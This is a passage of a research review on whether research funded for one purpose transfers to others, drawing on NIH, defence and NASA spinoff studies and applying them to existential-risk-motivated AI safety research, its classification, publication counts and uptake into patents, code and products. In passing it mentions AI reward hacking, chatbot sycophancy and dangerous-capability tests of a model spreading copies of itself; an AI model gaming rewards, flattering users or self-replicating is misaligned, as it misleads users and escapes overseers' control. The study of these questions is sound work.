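The value of the patents is harder to estimate. One calculation gives about $23 million in drug sales for each $10 million of grants, but it relies on very few drugs, and sales are neither profits nor improvements in health. Azoulay and colleagues declined to give a rate of return because they thought it would suggest too much confidence. Their method measures the effect of a small amount of unexpected funding, so it can't be used to estimate what would have happened if the NIH had never existed.

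This design is the most convincing of its kind, but AI safety lacks most of what the design requires. The average field in the study, weighted towards larger fields, received about $41 million, roughly what Open Philanthropy offered in its whole 2025 call for AI safety research. One of the largest calls in AI safety would therefore supply only about one of the study's 14,085 observations. Most AI safety funders also rely on judgement instead of a strict ranking, so the projects they support differ from those they reject in promise as well as in luck. The NIH also relies on judgement when it requests research on a particular problem, and Azoulay and colleagues excluded those grants. AI safety funders could keep scores and records of rejected applications for a later study, but with so few grants, that study would detect only large effects.

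### Research for defence

In one respect, military research is a better parallel for research on extinction risk than medical research is. Its funders are not trying to improve commercial products, whereas medical research and drug development both aim to treat disease.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used data on industries in many of the richer countries, and on individual firms in France, to examine whether government research funding leads companies to spend more or less of their own money on research. Here too, governments might favour industries that are already doing well, so the researchers looked for changes in funding that had another cause. They used defence research because military budgets, like space-race budgets, depend heavily on politics and foreign threats.

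The method uses each industry's usual share of a country's military research budget to predict how much its funding will change when the budget does. Suppose aerospace usually gets 30% of the budget and chemicals 2%. If the budget grows by $1 billion because of a war abroad, the method predicts an extra $300 million for aerospace and $20 million for chemicals. Private research should then grow faster in aerospace than in chemicals if public money encourages it, and more slowly if public money replaces it.

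Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-financed research in an industry or firm led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately financed research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, and the additional private research made firms more productive.

The amount of private money that follows each extra public dollar depends on how large private spending already is relative to government spending, so the percentages do not mean fifty or sixty cents per dollar. In an industry with $100 million of government research and $400 million of private research, 10% more government money is $10 million, and 5% to 6% more private money is $20 million to $24 million. Where private spending is small relative to government spending, the same percentages would add much less private money than the government added.

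So research can have commercial benefits even if its sponsor doesn't want any, which removes one objection to transfer. But the study measures research spending and productivity, not whether civilian products used military results. A firm might increase its own research because it learned something from a military project, or because it hopes to sell the military its next fighter jet. The second reason has no close equivalent in AI safety, where a foundation that pays for research on loss of control usually doesn't buy the resulting systems.

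The design also needs large changes in funding that are unrelated to progress in the field, and AI safety funding seldom changes in this way. When AI improves, people worry more about it and some of them fund safety research, while companies use the same improvements to build better products. We would therefore expect better products to follow a rise in safety funding even if the research contributed nothing.

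## Why claims about space programme spinoffs were overstated

Supporters of the US space agency NASA often defend its budget by pointing to spinoffs, civilian or commercial products that came out of research for another purpose. Their argument resembles the one for AI safety research, but economists have been testing it for much longer. Two especially popular estimates put the return to the economy at $7 and $23 for each dollar spent on NASA. Both come from economic studies of the 1970s, and neither study supports the way people later used its figure.

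### Seven dollars for every dollar

Hertzfeld, in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, a review from the mid-1980s, discusses a 1971 report by the Midwest Research Institute that put NASA's return at 7 to 1. The institute worked mostly by elimination:

1. It took the growth in US productivity and subtracted what more labour and capital could explain.
2. It subtracted estimates for other causes, such as education, health and economies of scale.
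3. It credited everything left over to research.
4. It estimated how this remainder had risen with past spending on all US research, public and private, and gave NASA a share in proportion to its spending.

The institute concluded that the $29 billion NASA spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, or about $7 for each dollar.

The third step overcredits research, because it counts any other improvement that the institute couldn't explain, such as better management, as a result of research. The fourth step is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the figure to defend NASA. The institute assumed, without checking, that NASA's research was exactly as productive as the average, so the same calculation would have given a return of $7 per dollar for any kind of research.

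### Twenty-three dollars for every dollar

The higher figure comes from Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, a study that NASA commissioned from the forecasting firm Chase Econometric Associates. Unlike the Midwest institute, Evans estimated a separate effect for NASA. His equation was meant to explain yearly growth in US productivity from 1960 to 1974:

growth = −1.81 + 0.426 N + 0.074 R + 0.031 M − 0.157 C

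N is NASA's research spending and R is all other research spending, both as shares of gross national product (GNP, the total output of a country's residents). Each is a weighted average over earlier years, with the most weight on spending five years before. M measures the shift towards high-technology industries, and C measures how close the economy was to full capacity.

Evans then put the estimated effect of NASA's research into a model of the whole economy. He simulated what would happen if NASA spent an extra $1 billion a year from 1975 to 1984. The table gives some of the results in billions of dollars at 1958 prices, with running totals calculated from his yearly figures.

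| Year | Extra spending so far | Extra GNP that year | Extra GNP so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1978 | 4 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| 1980 | 6 | 6.2 | 18.4 |
| 1982 | 8 | 13.8 | 42.5 |
| 1984 | 10 | 23.3 | 83.6 |

The famous $23 billion is the extra output in 1984 alone. People who turned it into "$23 for every dollar" divided it by one year's extra spending, but in the simulation NASA had spent a total of $10 billion extra by then. Over the decade, each extra dollar of spending in the model produces about $8 of extra output.

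The $8 figure would be higher over a longer period, because in the model the yearly gain keeps growing by about $5 billion a year after 1984. Evans also calculated the effect of a single extra $1 billion in 1975, leaving out its wider effects on demand. The gains total $14 billion by the end of 1984, which is the source of another popular ratio, 14 to 1. He expressed the same result as a yearly return of 43%. All these figures come from one model, and their reliability depends on its equation.

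### What the auditors found

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the study. A summary of GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) and later accounts of the review give four main objections:

- **Size of the benefits.** Evans had not proved convincingly that they were as large as he stated. About $21 billion of the $23 billion depended on the estimated effect on technology and productivity. The rest was the ordinary stimulus from government spending.
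- **Stability.** According to Hertzfeld, the GAO found a great deal of instability in the equation.
- **Alternatives.** Other government spending, such as defence procurement or energy research, could have similar effects, and so could tax cuts. The GAO therefore thought that the results were "not crucial" to decisions about NASA's budget, in a passage quoted by Pike (1995), in *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables*.
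- **Scope.** Evans did not try to evaluate how well NASA did its main work, such as space exploration and satellite communication. A complete evaluation would need other kinds of study, although the GAO considered this one useful as exploratory research.

The equation might be unstable because Evans used only 15 yearly observations to estimate five numbers, after also choosing how to spread the effect of research over time. NASA's spending rose steeply in the early 1960s, peaked mid-decade and then fell by more than half, so anything else that first raised productivity growth and later lowered it could look like an effect of NASA. Hertzfeld suspected that the equation reflected coincidences with the business cycle.

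The coefficients are another reason for doubt. Taken at face value, 0.426 and 0.074 mean that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity almost six times as much as a dollar of other research. Much of that other research came from companies trying to make their production cheaper or their products better, while NASA was trying to reach the Moon. It would be surprising if NASA's research had raised productivity so much more without aiming to.

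Evans defended the equation by reporting that he had calculated sixty versions, including one that combined all the changes his critics had suggested, and that the general conclusions held. Hertzfeld describes the sixty versions as a search for the equation that looked best to the analysts, with poorly documented criteria. On either account, they are much weaker evidence than sixty independent tests, because they all use the same short period of history and a coincidence in that period could affect every one of them.

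A better test came in 1980, when NASA asked Chase to repeat the study with a longer and more carefully checked data series. The estimated effect of NASA's research was no longer statistically different from zero. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also looked for effects in individual industries and found a positive effect in 3, a negative effect in 33 and no clear effect in 16.

Hertzfeld did not conclude from this that NASA's research was worthless or harmful. NASA's research spending was only about 0.25% of GNP, less than the margin of error in GNP estimates, so this kind of study could easily miss a real benefit. The later results leave the total benefit unknown, but they remove most of the reason to believe it was enormous.

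### Counting the products

Another way to measure spinoffs is to find the products and add up what they earned. Pike, a space policy analyst, used such a count to attack the popular ratios. The Chapman Research Group prepared the count for NASA in 1989, using technologies featured in NASA's annual *Spinoff* report from 1978 to 1986.

Chapman identified over $21 billion in sales and savings, but only about $5 billion came from products, processes or companies that would not have existed without NASA's technology, including $1.6 billion from medical instruments. NASA's contribution to the other $16 billion ranged from substantial to very small. Most of that, more than $10 billion, was additional sales of commercial aircraft.

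Pike compared the $5 billion with NASA's total budget over the same years, about $55 billion, and concluded that spinoffs had returned ten cents on the dollar. Crediting NASA with the whole $21 billion raises the return to only about 38 cents. These figures are a useful corrective to estimates of $7 or $23, but they aren't reliable either. Chapman counted only technologies that NASA had chosen to publicise, and companies may use an invention without telling NASA. Comparing sales and spending over the same years also ignores the delay between them. In a sample of 87 inventions that Hertzfeld studied, the first commercial use came an average of 5.2 years after NASA first funded the contractor, so some of the sales came from earlier budgets and some of the spending would pay off later.

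Pike also overstated his case in places. He wrote that the popular studies had simply assumed an average return for NASA. The Midwest institute did, but Evans estimated NASA's effect separately, though badly. Pike concluded by claiming that NASA's payoff was about a hundred times worse than the commercial economy's. For that to be true, companies would have to earn about $10 for each dollar, but his own figure for a typical commercial return was 20%.

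Pike's broader argument is stronger than his calculations. Companies choose research projects partly by expected profit, and drop those that look unprofitable. Governments choose projects for many other reasons, so there is little basis for assuming that their research will earn a commercial return. Pike also thought that supporters of spinoffs overestimated how often a lack of technology holds companies back. Betamax video cassettes, for example, worked but failed in the market. Similarly, an AI company may have plenty of workable safety techniques but no commercial reason to use them.

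Surveys of companies produced more moderate ratios. A 1978 study for the European Space Agency, based on interviews with the agency's main contractors, estimated benefits of 2.7 times the value of their contracts. Only 22% of these benefits came from technology, while the largest share, about 35%, came from a more skilled workforce. This may be a real advantage of difficult missions, but it comes from training people rather than from using the research results.

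The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at NASA* (2026) found that small businesses obtained more than three dollars of other NASA funding for every dollar they received through these programs. The committee warned against reading this ratio as a return on investment, because the three dollars were also NASA spending. It also declined to make strong causal claims, because it had few years of data on applicants and no clear cutoff between those who won funding and those who didn't.

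### What the race to the Moon did for local industry

Spinoffs should have been likely during the space race. NASA's budget grew from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it was 4.4% of federal spending. About 90% of the people working on NASA's programmes in 1965 worked for private contractors, which could have used what they learned in other products.

In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) examined how this money affected US manufacturing. They faced a version of the reflection problem, because NASA wanted the best technology available and gave contracts to firms that might have grown quickly anyway. To identify the technologies a space programme required without relying on NASA's choices, they used declassified Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reports on the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union did not trade or share knowledge with the United States in these fields, so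 its choices did not depend on which American industries were strong.

As Kantor and Whalley explain in their 2023 working paper, the method had four main steps:

1. They collected scientific terms from CIA reports on Soviet space technology.
2. They searched for the same terms in US patents from before 1958, the year Congress created NASA.
3. They used the matches to score each industry in each county, such as electronics in Los Angeles County, on how closely its early patents resembled space technology.
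4. They compared growth before and after the space race began, both between high and low scores and between space industries and other industries. The space industries were electronics and transport equipment, which received nearly 90% of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors.

A hypothetical example shows why the comparison with other industries is needed. Suppose output in space industries grows by 90% in places whose early patents resembled space technology and by 50% elsewhere, a difference of 40 percentage points. The places with such patents may have been more inventive in general. If other industries also grew by 5 points more in those places, the method subtracts the 5 points, leaving 35 as the estimated effect of the space race.

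The data covered 86 urban counties and 19 industries from 1947 to 1992. The high-scoring industries had not been growing noticeably faster than the others before the space race, which makes the comparison more believable.

The American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with the two economists, reports that the industries that benefited from NASA's money grew by about 35% to 50% in employment, output and capital. The economists found no sign that this growth spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The industries that grew did not become much more productive. The effects were not much bigger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, which matters because a new technology can take decades to pay off.

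Kantor and Whalley also estimated that each extra dollar spent on NASA contractors raised local output by about 30 cents, a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for government spending.

The multiplier deserves some caution because it is a very large revision of the 2023 working paper's estimate of 1.6. But the working paper also described NASA's effect as similar to that of ordinary government spending, and it too found no local technological spillovers. The case against a special benefit from space spending therefore doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

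These findings look discouraging next to those of Moretti and colleagues, who found that defence research led companies to do more research of their own and made them more productive. One possible explanation is that NASA spent mostly on development. By its own estimate, as Hertzfeld reports, about 91% of its budget went to development and 9% to basic research. Kantor argues that the space race mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development, and that spending on fundamental science might have larger spillovers. AI safety researchers spend much less on building hardware than NASA did, and many of them publish methods that anyone can copy. These differences make NASA's record a poor basis for predicting how much AI safety research will transfer, though it is still a good reason to distrust easy claims about spinoffs.

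### Satellites and the value of the mission

A comparison between counties can miss benefits that reach the whole country. If a weather satellite helps farmers and airlines everywhere, output rises in counties with and without NASA contractors, and the difference between them stays the same. Kantor and Whalley acknowledged in their working paper that their estimates probably understate technological spillovers. The estimates left out NASA's own laboratories, its spending at universities, effects abroad and everything outside manufacturing.

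Communications satellites are probably the best example of what such a study misses. Hertzfeld reports that, after adjusting for inflation, renting a transponder (the part of a satellite that relays signals) cost $650,000 a year on one satellite in 1972 and $280,000 on another in 1982. International satellite traffic grew from almost nothing in 1966 to more than 51,000 half-circuits in 1982. A temporary oversupply of satellites caused some of the fall in price, but customers still got a cheaper service, and many of them had no connection with a NASA contractor.

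Corrado, Cropper and Rao (2023) also give a more favourable account in *Space exploration and economic growth*. They find the largest effects on growth in the early decades of space activity, the same period in which Kantor and Whalley found so little, but they write that it is not yet clear whether new spending could repeat those effects.

Satellites are better evidence for the value of space programmes than for the value of spinoffs, because many of them do what they were built to do, such as relaying calls or monitoring the weather. The equivalent in AI would be research on present systems that improves those systems, which is not transfer.

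A mission can also be worth its cost without any side benefits. Whalley suggests judging the Moon landing by how much people value sending someone to the Moon and bringing them back. Hertzfeld similarly sees no reason a government mission must earn an economic return. This defence doesn't depend on the spinoff ratios, so it isn't evidence that they are accurate.

### Five errors to check for

The history of NASA's spinoffs suggests five checks for any claim that research for one purpose has paid off in another.

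Claims about spinoffs were overstated partly because they counted only successes. In an analysis of NASA's licences from 1959 to 1979, Hertzfeld found that companies had commercialised 54 of the agency's 3,512 patented inventions, about 1.5%. He preferred to divide by the 197 inventions that companies had licensed on a non-exclusive basis, which gives 27%. That is a reasonable way to judge how well licensing worked, since NASA patented many inventions for other reasons. But the public paid for the research behind all 3,512, and for much more that never led to a patent.

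Claims about spinoffs were overstated when they ignored what would have happened anyway. The consulting firm Mathematica handled this problem unusually well in a 1975 study of four technologies, including the integrated circuits used in computers. Private firms were already investing in these technologies, so Mathematica estimated only how much sooner they came into use because of NASA. It valued this head start at about $7 billion over ten years. The study covered only successful technologies and left out NASA's costs, but its approach was far more reasonable than crediting NASA with the whole value of the microchip. Smaller benefits are often time savings too. In a 1978 survey of people who had requested technical information from NASA, slightly fewer than half reported a benefit. Of these, 61% said they had learned about a process or product sooner than they otherwise would have.

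**Crediting adopted inventions as original.** According to Kantor and Whalley, NASA considered magnetic resonance imaging, a common medical scan, a spinoff because it had helped develop the technology. Yet the 2003 Nobel Prize for discoveries behind the technique went to two university scientists, Paul Lauterbur and Peter Mansfield. NASA can improve or popularise a technology without having invented it, and an honest count would credit it only for that contribution. A 1990 German study, which Pike quotes, searched patents for spinoffs from space research and found few clear cases. Most of the technologies had several purposes from the start, inside and outside the space industry.

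Some claims about spinoffs left out costs. The $10 billion in aircraft sales that Chapman found was revenue, and manufacturers had to pay for metal, engines and wages, so the net benefit was much smaller. In 1977 the consulting firm Mathtech estimated that zinc-rich coatings from NASA's research returned $340 for every dollar, but it counted only the costs of further development and transfer to industry. Leaving out the original research was reasonable, since NASA would have paid for it anyway. The estimate is evidence that NASA should transfer coatings it has already developed, but it can't be used to judge whether developing coatings for spacecraft is a sensible way to get better paint.

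Claims about spinoffs were overstated partly because they ignored what the money could have done elsewhere. Evans, whose study produced the $23 figure, made this comparison in a separate short-run forecast that moved about $1 billion from other federal programmes to NASA and kept total spending the same. Employment rose by 28,000 in four industries, including aircraft and missiles, and fell in others, such as shipbuilding and furniture. Manufacturing as a whole gained about 20,000 jobs. Real GNP was $820.7 billion with or without the shift.

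## Identifying research motivated by existential risk and tracking its publications

Research motivated by existential risk is harder to identify than NASA's research, which is easy to identify because NASA paid for it. Universities, companies and non-profits all produce research motivated by existential risk, and researchers often don't say in print why they did the work. Anyone counting how often companies use this research must first decide which papers to include.

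### Four ways to sort papers

Most counts sort papers by topic, because a program can do this from titles and abstracts. But people disagree about whether a topic, such as reward hacking, concerns future AI or present products. Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, treated it as a long-term topic, and thought that near-term uses such as transport and medicine were driving research on robustness. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, included reward hacking both in their definition of alignment research and in a list of keywords for risks from AI already in use.

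Researchers also disagree about which topics count as safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences. Their definition of safety included robustness and explainability. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrower definition covering misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva classified 27% as safety, 31% as ordinary reliability research, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

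Sorting by stated motive is closer to what a study of transfer needs. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) collects research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. One aim was to help donors compare organisations. A paper could qualify without mentioning transformative AI, because some researchers work at institutions where the subject would seem too strange. This rule is sensible, but the compilers sometimes had to guess the researchers' motives.

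Such guesses are not very reliable. Silva had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper or only a side note. They agreed on 85% of papers, but most papers passed, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A measure less sensitive to lopsided results gave 0.79. Judging whether the author was worried about extinction would probably be harder still.

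Sorting papers by funder requires less guesswork, because papers usually acknowledge their grants. However, a foundation concerned about extinction may fund a researcher who isn't, and company employees often have no grant to acknowledge. Their employer may fund research both to prevent a catastrophe and to improve the chatbot it sells.

Sorting by author network assumes that people who write papers together have similar motives. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors, but 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords. The published rates for safety (73.5%), ethics (68.2%) and both together (83.1%) are exactly consistent with every collaboration being within safety, within ethics or between the two, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned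 each of them to one side. An author network is least helpful for sorting mixed authors, who may be the most likely to carry ideas between fields.

The four methods can give very different results for robustness research. Dan Hendrycks has written about both robustness and existential risk. When a reader suggested some of his papers for the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of the compilers called them "very borderline". The compiler added them but expected them to be removed in a later review, because someone would probably have done the work even if nobody had cared about the safety of transformative AI.

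Suppose a robustness paper measures how many more mistakes image classifiers make in snow and fog. Its abstract mentions self-driving cars, a government science agency paid for the work, and the author also writes about extinction with colleagues at a non-profit.

| Sorted by | Evidence | Motivated by existential risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Robustness of image classifiers | Unclear (safety for Roytburg and Miller, reliability for Silva) |
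| Stated motive | Self-driving cars | No |
| Funder | Government science agency | No |
| Author network | Co-authors who study extinction | Yes |

The compiler's doubt about Hendrycks's papers was about whether someone else would have written them anyway. A researcher can be motivated by fear of extinction and still write a paper that someone else would have written soon afterwards. A database that leaves out such papers will make research motivated by existential risk look more original than it is. It will probably also make that research look less useful, because other people are most likely to produce the results that companies badly want.

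### How many safety papers there are

The large counts of safety papers all classify papers by topic, and their totals vary widely because they cover different sets of publications. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the search engine Semantic Scholar to count papers on language models published in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. By contrast, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers only technical papers from three companies.

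| Source | Papers searched | Period | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Over 250,000 on language models | Late 2022 to late 2024 | Nearly 50,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 from 12 conferences | 2020 to 2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics |
| Silva | 69,290 from 10 conferences | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI from 5 companies and 6 universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178, including fairness and privacy |
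| *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 |

These numbers don't measure how much existential-risk-motivated research exists, because they include people with other motives and most of the counts leave out a lot of relevant work. Juric and colleagues noted, for example, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its work. Peer-reviewed papers that directly discuss extinction are also rare. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, they were in the smallest of the eight groups.

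Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers at the ten conferences, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Within safety research, agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents, fell from 18% of papers to less than 1%, while research on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 shares for both topics are unreliable because they are based on only 34 papers.

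This change has two plausible explanations. Researchers who feared extinction may have switched from theory to experiments on real models, which would make it easier for companies to use their results. Or new researchers may have joined because companies were selling chatbots that people could attack. Their work might improve products a great deal, but it would not count as transfer here because existential risk did not motivate it.

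*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* is more relevant to whether companies would have done the research anyway. It sorted the 80 papers into nine approaches and considered how strong an incentive companies had to work on each. It identified three areas in which companies had published little or nothing and seemed unlikely to gain a much stronger incentive. If outside research in one of these areas improved a company's product, it would be harder to argue that the company would soon have done the same work itself.

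### Company research before and after release

Strauss and colleagues examined whether researchers study AI before or after its release. They searched titles and abstracts for safety terms, then used a language model to check the results and sort them into eight categories. They divided the credit for joint papers, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

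Company research was concentrated in alignment and testing, two categories that mostly concern models before release. In a separate keyword search, Strauss and colleagues looked for papers on high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Such papers made up 4% of all company papers on generative AI (67 of 1,527) and 6% of all university papers on generative AI (217 of 3,578), not just those on safety.

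The gap between companies and universities varied by subject. Universities had 53 papers on misinformation and companies had 8, but universities had 28 on accuracy and companies had 24. The search probably missed some relevant work. For example, its published terms for medicine include hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, but not patients or doctors.

The other 96% of company papers may still have affected products, because a training method that a company applies before release can improve what users get. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. Their figures therefore provide little evidence about uptake, the second link. They are more relevant to the fourth link, net benefit, because they suggest that researchers publish little about how safety methods work in actual use. The database contained only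 four papers on moderation and filtering, even though filters are a standard part of deployed systems.

Strauss and colleagues blame these gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on "x-risk" ideology. They argue that people who fear a future catastrophe see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study models in isolation and neglect the products built around them. Strauss and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their data don't record motives, but some of its implications can be compared with the evidence.

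If existential-risk thinking in companies were the main cause, companies should neglect high-stakes uses much more than universities do. The difference is about two percentage points. Strauss and colleagues argue that the same thinking later spread to universities, which could explain the small gap. But this makes their claim difficult to test, because either a large or a small gap would be consistent with it.

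Companies and researchers that worry about extinction sometimes study problems that chatbot users have today. Strauss and colleagues describe three papers from Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with users or flatter them. Their example of research on persuasion comes from a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, which also checks whether a model can spread copies of itself. These few papers were hand-picked, so they can't establish a general pattern.

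Silva's counts are another reason to doubt a strong version of the claim. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were on the topics most specific to catastrophe: control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, and biological risk. This doesn't rule out a wider influence, because researchers can work on interpretability or alignment training out of fear of extinction, and the count excluded workshops, preprints and company reports.

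Strauss and colleagues write that OpenAI moved away from studying AI after release and towards both existential risks and profitable applications. If those two changes happened together, commercial pressure alone could explain the neglect of deployed products. Existential-risk thinking may have contributed to the neglect, but the evidence that it did is weak.

### Benchmarks and real users

Silva looked at the evidence in 2,182 safety papers. About 94% used automated metrics, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Only 1.1% studied people, 0.4% audited a system, and 0.8%, or about 17 papers, drew on deployed systems. Ethics researchers drew on deployed systems more often, but still in only 4.8% of papers.

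These percentages come from a language model that read titles and abstracts, so they miss papers that mention a deployed system only in the main text. Even if the true share were several times higher, it would still be small.

Like the figures on release, this is mainly evidence about net benefit. A company can adopt a method that researchers tested only on a benchmark, and it can test the method on real users without publishing the results. Outsiders then have little basis for judging whether the method helped.

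Silva also found that evidence of harm from safety measures can appear outside the safety literature. Several papers, presented and published as ethics research, reported that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers or alignment training harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. Someone who estimated the benefits of safety research from safety papers alone could therefore count the abusive messages a filter blocks and miss the harmless ones it blocks.

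### From papers to patents and code

*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) comes closer to measuring uptake. It covers responsible AI, a field concerned mostly with fairness, privacy and similar problems in present systems. The field is a useful comparison group because fear of extinction does not usually motivate this research.

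The study started with 174,705 papers from 2015 to 2022 and used software to compare each abstract with a list of terms such as fairness and accountability. It kept roughly the closest 1%, or 1,747 papers, so this count mostly depends on the chosen cutoff and doesn't measure the size of the field. The study then checked whether a US patent had cited each paper and whether a public code repository was linked to it.

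| Topic | Papers | Cited by a patent | Linked to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |

Altogether, patents cited 5.6% of the papers, and 49% had code. Both rates are probably higher than in the field as a whole, because Septiandri and colleagues dropped papers with fewer academic citations than years since publication, which removed some of the least influential work. They also built their collection partly from 57,754 papers already known to have public code.

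A link to code is weak evidence of uptake, because researchers often publish code that nobody else uses. Chu and colleagues tried to run the code for 31 language-model safety benchmarks, allowing up to four hours of setup and debugging for each. Although 87% of the benchmarks had public code, only 39% had code that ran without modification. Benchmarks with ready-to-run code got more citations from other papers, as did those by prominent authors, but these citations don't measure use in products.

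### How to read the survival curve

A simple percentage of papers cited by patents understates the eventual rate for recent papers, which have had less time to be cited. If a paper came out in 2021 and the data end in 2022, the lack of a patent citation is little evidence that it will never get one. Septiandri and colleagues therefore used a survival curve, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Here, a paper "survives" until a patent cites it.

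The chance of surviving to time t is:

S(t) = Π (1 − d_i / n_i)

The symbol Π means the product of the terms for each year up to t. In year i, n_i is the number of papers still uncited and under observation, and d_i is the number that get their first citation.

Suppose researchers follow 100 papers. In the first year, patents cite 2 of them. Another 18 are so new that the data end before their second year. Of the remaining 80, patents cite 4 in the second year. A simple count gives 6 out of 100, or 6%. The survival method gives (1 − 2/100) × (1 − 4/80) = 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, so an estimated 6.9% of papers get a citation within two years. This estimate is higher because it leaves the 18 new papers out of the second-year calculation, while the simple count treats them as uncited. It assumes that patents would have cited the new papers at about the same rate as the older ones, which is risky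 in a field that changes quickly.

Septiandri and colleagues write that papers take more than eight years on average to reach patents and one year to reach code. Their data on papers and patents end in 2022, so even the oldest papers had only about eight years to collect a patent citation, and 94% of all the papers had none. The eight-year figure therefore probably means that a paper was still more likely than not to lack a patent citation after eight years. It doesn't mean that papers cited in patents typically wait that long.

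The delay before patents cite papers is a serious problem for any similar study of AI safety. About 85% of the safety papers in Silva's collection date from 2024 or 2025. If patents took a similar time to cite them, a count made now would find very few citations, even if companies were using the research.

### A comparison that doesn't fit

Septiandri and colleagues also report that 16.9% of computer vision papers and 18.7% of language processing papers went into patents or code, and that the rates for responsible AI were lower.

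Their table contradicts this. It lists 97 responsible-AI papers with patent citations and 860 with code. They report elsewhere that 63 papers had both, so 894, or 51% of the total, had at least one. That is nearly three times the rates they give for the other two fields.

One possible explanation is that the figures for computer vision and language processing cover patents alone, although Septiandri and colleagues explicitly describe them as covering patents or code. If they do cover patents alone, the comparable rate for responsible AI is 5.6%, which is indeed lower. Unless the researchers clarify the calculation, the comparison can't show whether responsible AI is ahead or behind.

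The rates in the table could still serve as a baseline. If papers motivated by existential risk, selected in the same way and followed for the same length of time, had similar rates, that would suggest the research is no further from practical use than work on fairness and privacy. Similar rates would not show what companies would have done without the research.

Averages could also hide most of the effect. The 97 papers that patents cited were 5.6% of the total but had 37% of the academic citations. If influence on products is even more concentrated, one missing paper could change the result. The data of Strauss and colleagues appear to omit the about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions. The data include only 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's research.

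### No study of products by motive

No published study appears to sort AI safety papers by motive and then follow them into products. Existing studies cover parts of this task. Riedel and Deibel sorted papers by motive but did not track their use. Septiandri and colleagues tracked patents and code, but for research with other aims. Strauss and colleagues counted publications by the companies that build the products, but did not track which results those companies used.

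Combining the first two approaches would be a reasonable start. Researchers could take the papers in the database, find similar papers by people with other motives, and compare how often patents and code repositories draw on each group. This comparison would still miss methods that a company adopted without patenting them or releasing the code, and most companies don't publish full records of how they build their systems. For now, evidence of uptake has to come from companies' own descriptions of individual techniques they have used.

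## Which alignment techniques reached products

A developer can cite a safety paper without using it, use the technique to examine a model before release, train the model with it, or run it while people use the product. These four levels of uptake need different evidence. For examination before release and training, the most useful document is often the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its training, tests and safeguards.

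| Grade | What the developer does | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Refers to the result | The reference itself |
| Testing | Examines a model with the technique before release | A system card or audit report that names the technique, the model and the finding |
| Training | Trains a released model with the technique | An account of that model's training that names the technique |
| Running | Applies the technique to requests or answers while serving users | A statement that names the product, ideally with the version and date |

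If a hypothetical chatbot firm praised a paper on a probe it could not use, the probe would receive only the lowest grade. The grades measure how close a technique came to users, not how much it helped them. An audit that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model could easily do more good than a monitor that runs all day and catches nothing.

General statements aren't enough to grade a particular technique. Anthropic writes on its *Alignment* page that its researchers develop methods and datasets for training Claude. This is decent evidence that some alignment research reaches training, but it doesn't identify which research. Almost all the evidence comes from developers, who have an interest in making their research look useful.

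### Activation probes in Gemini

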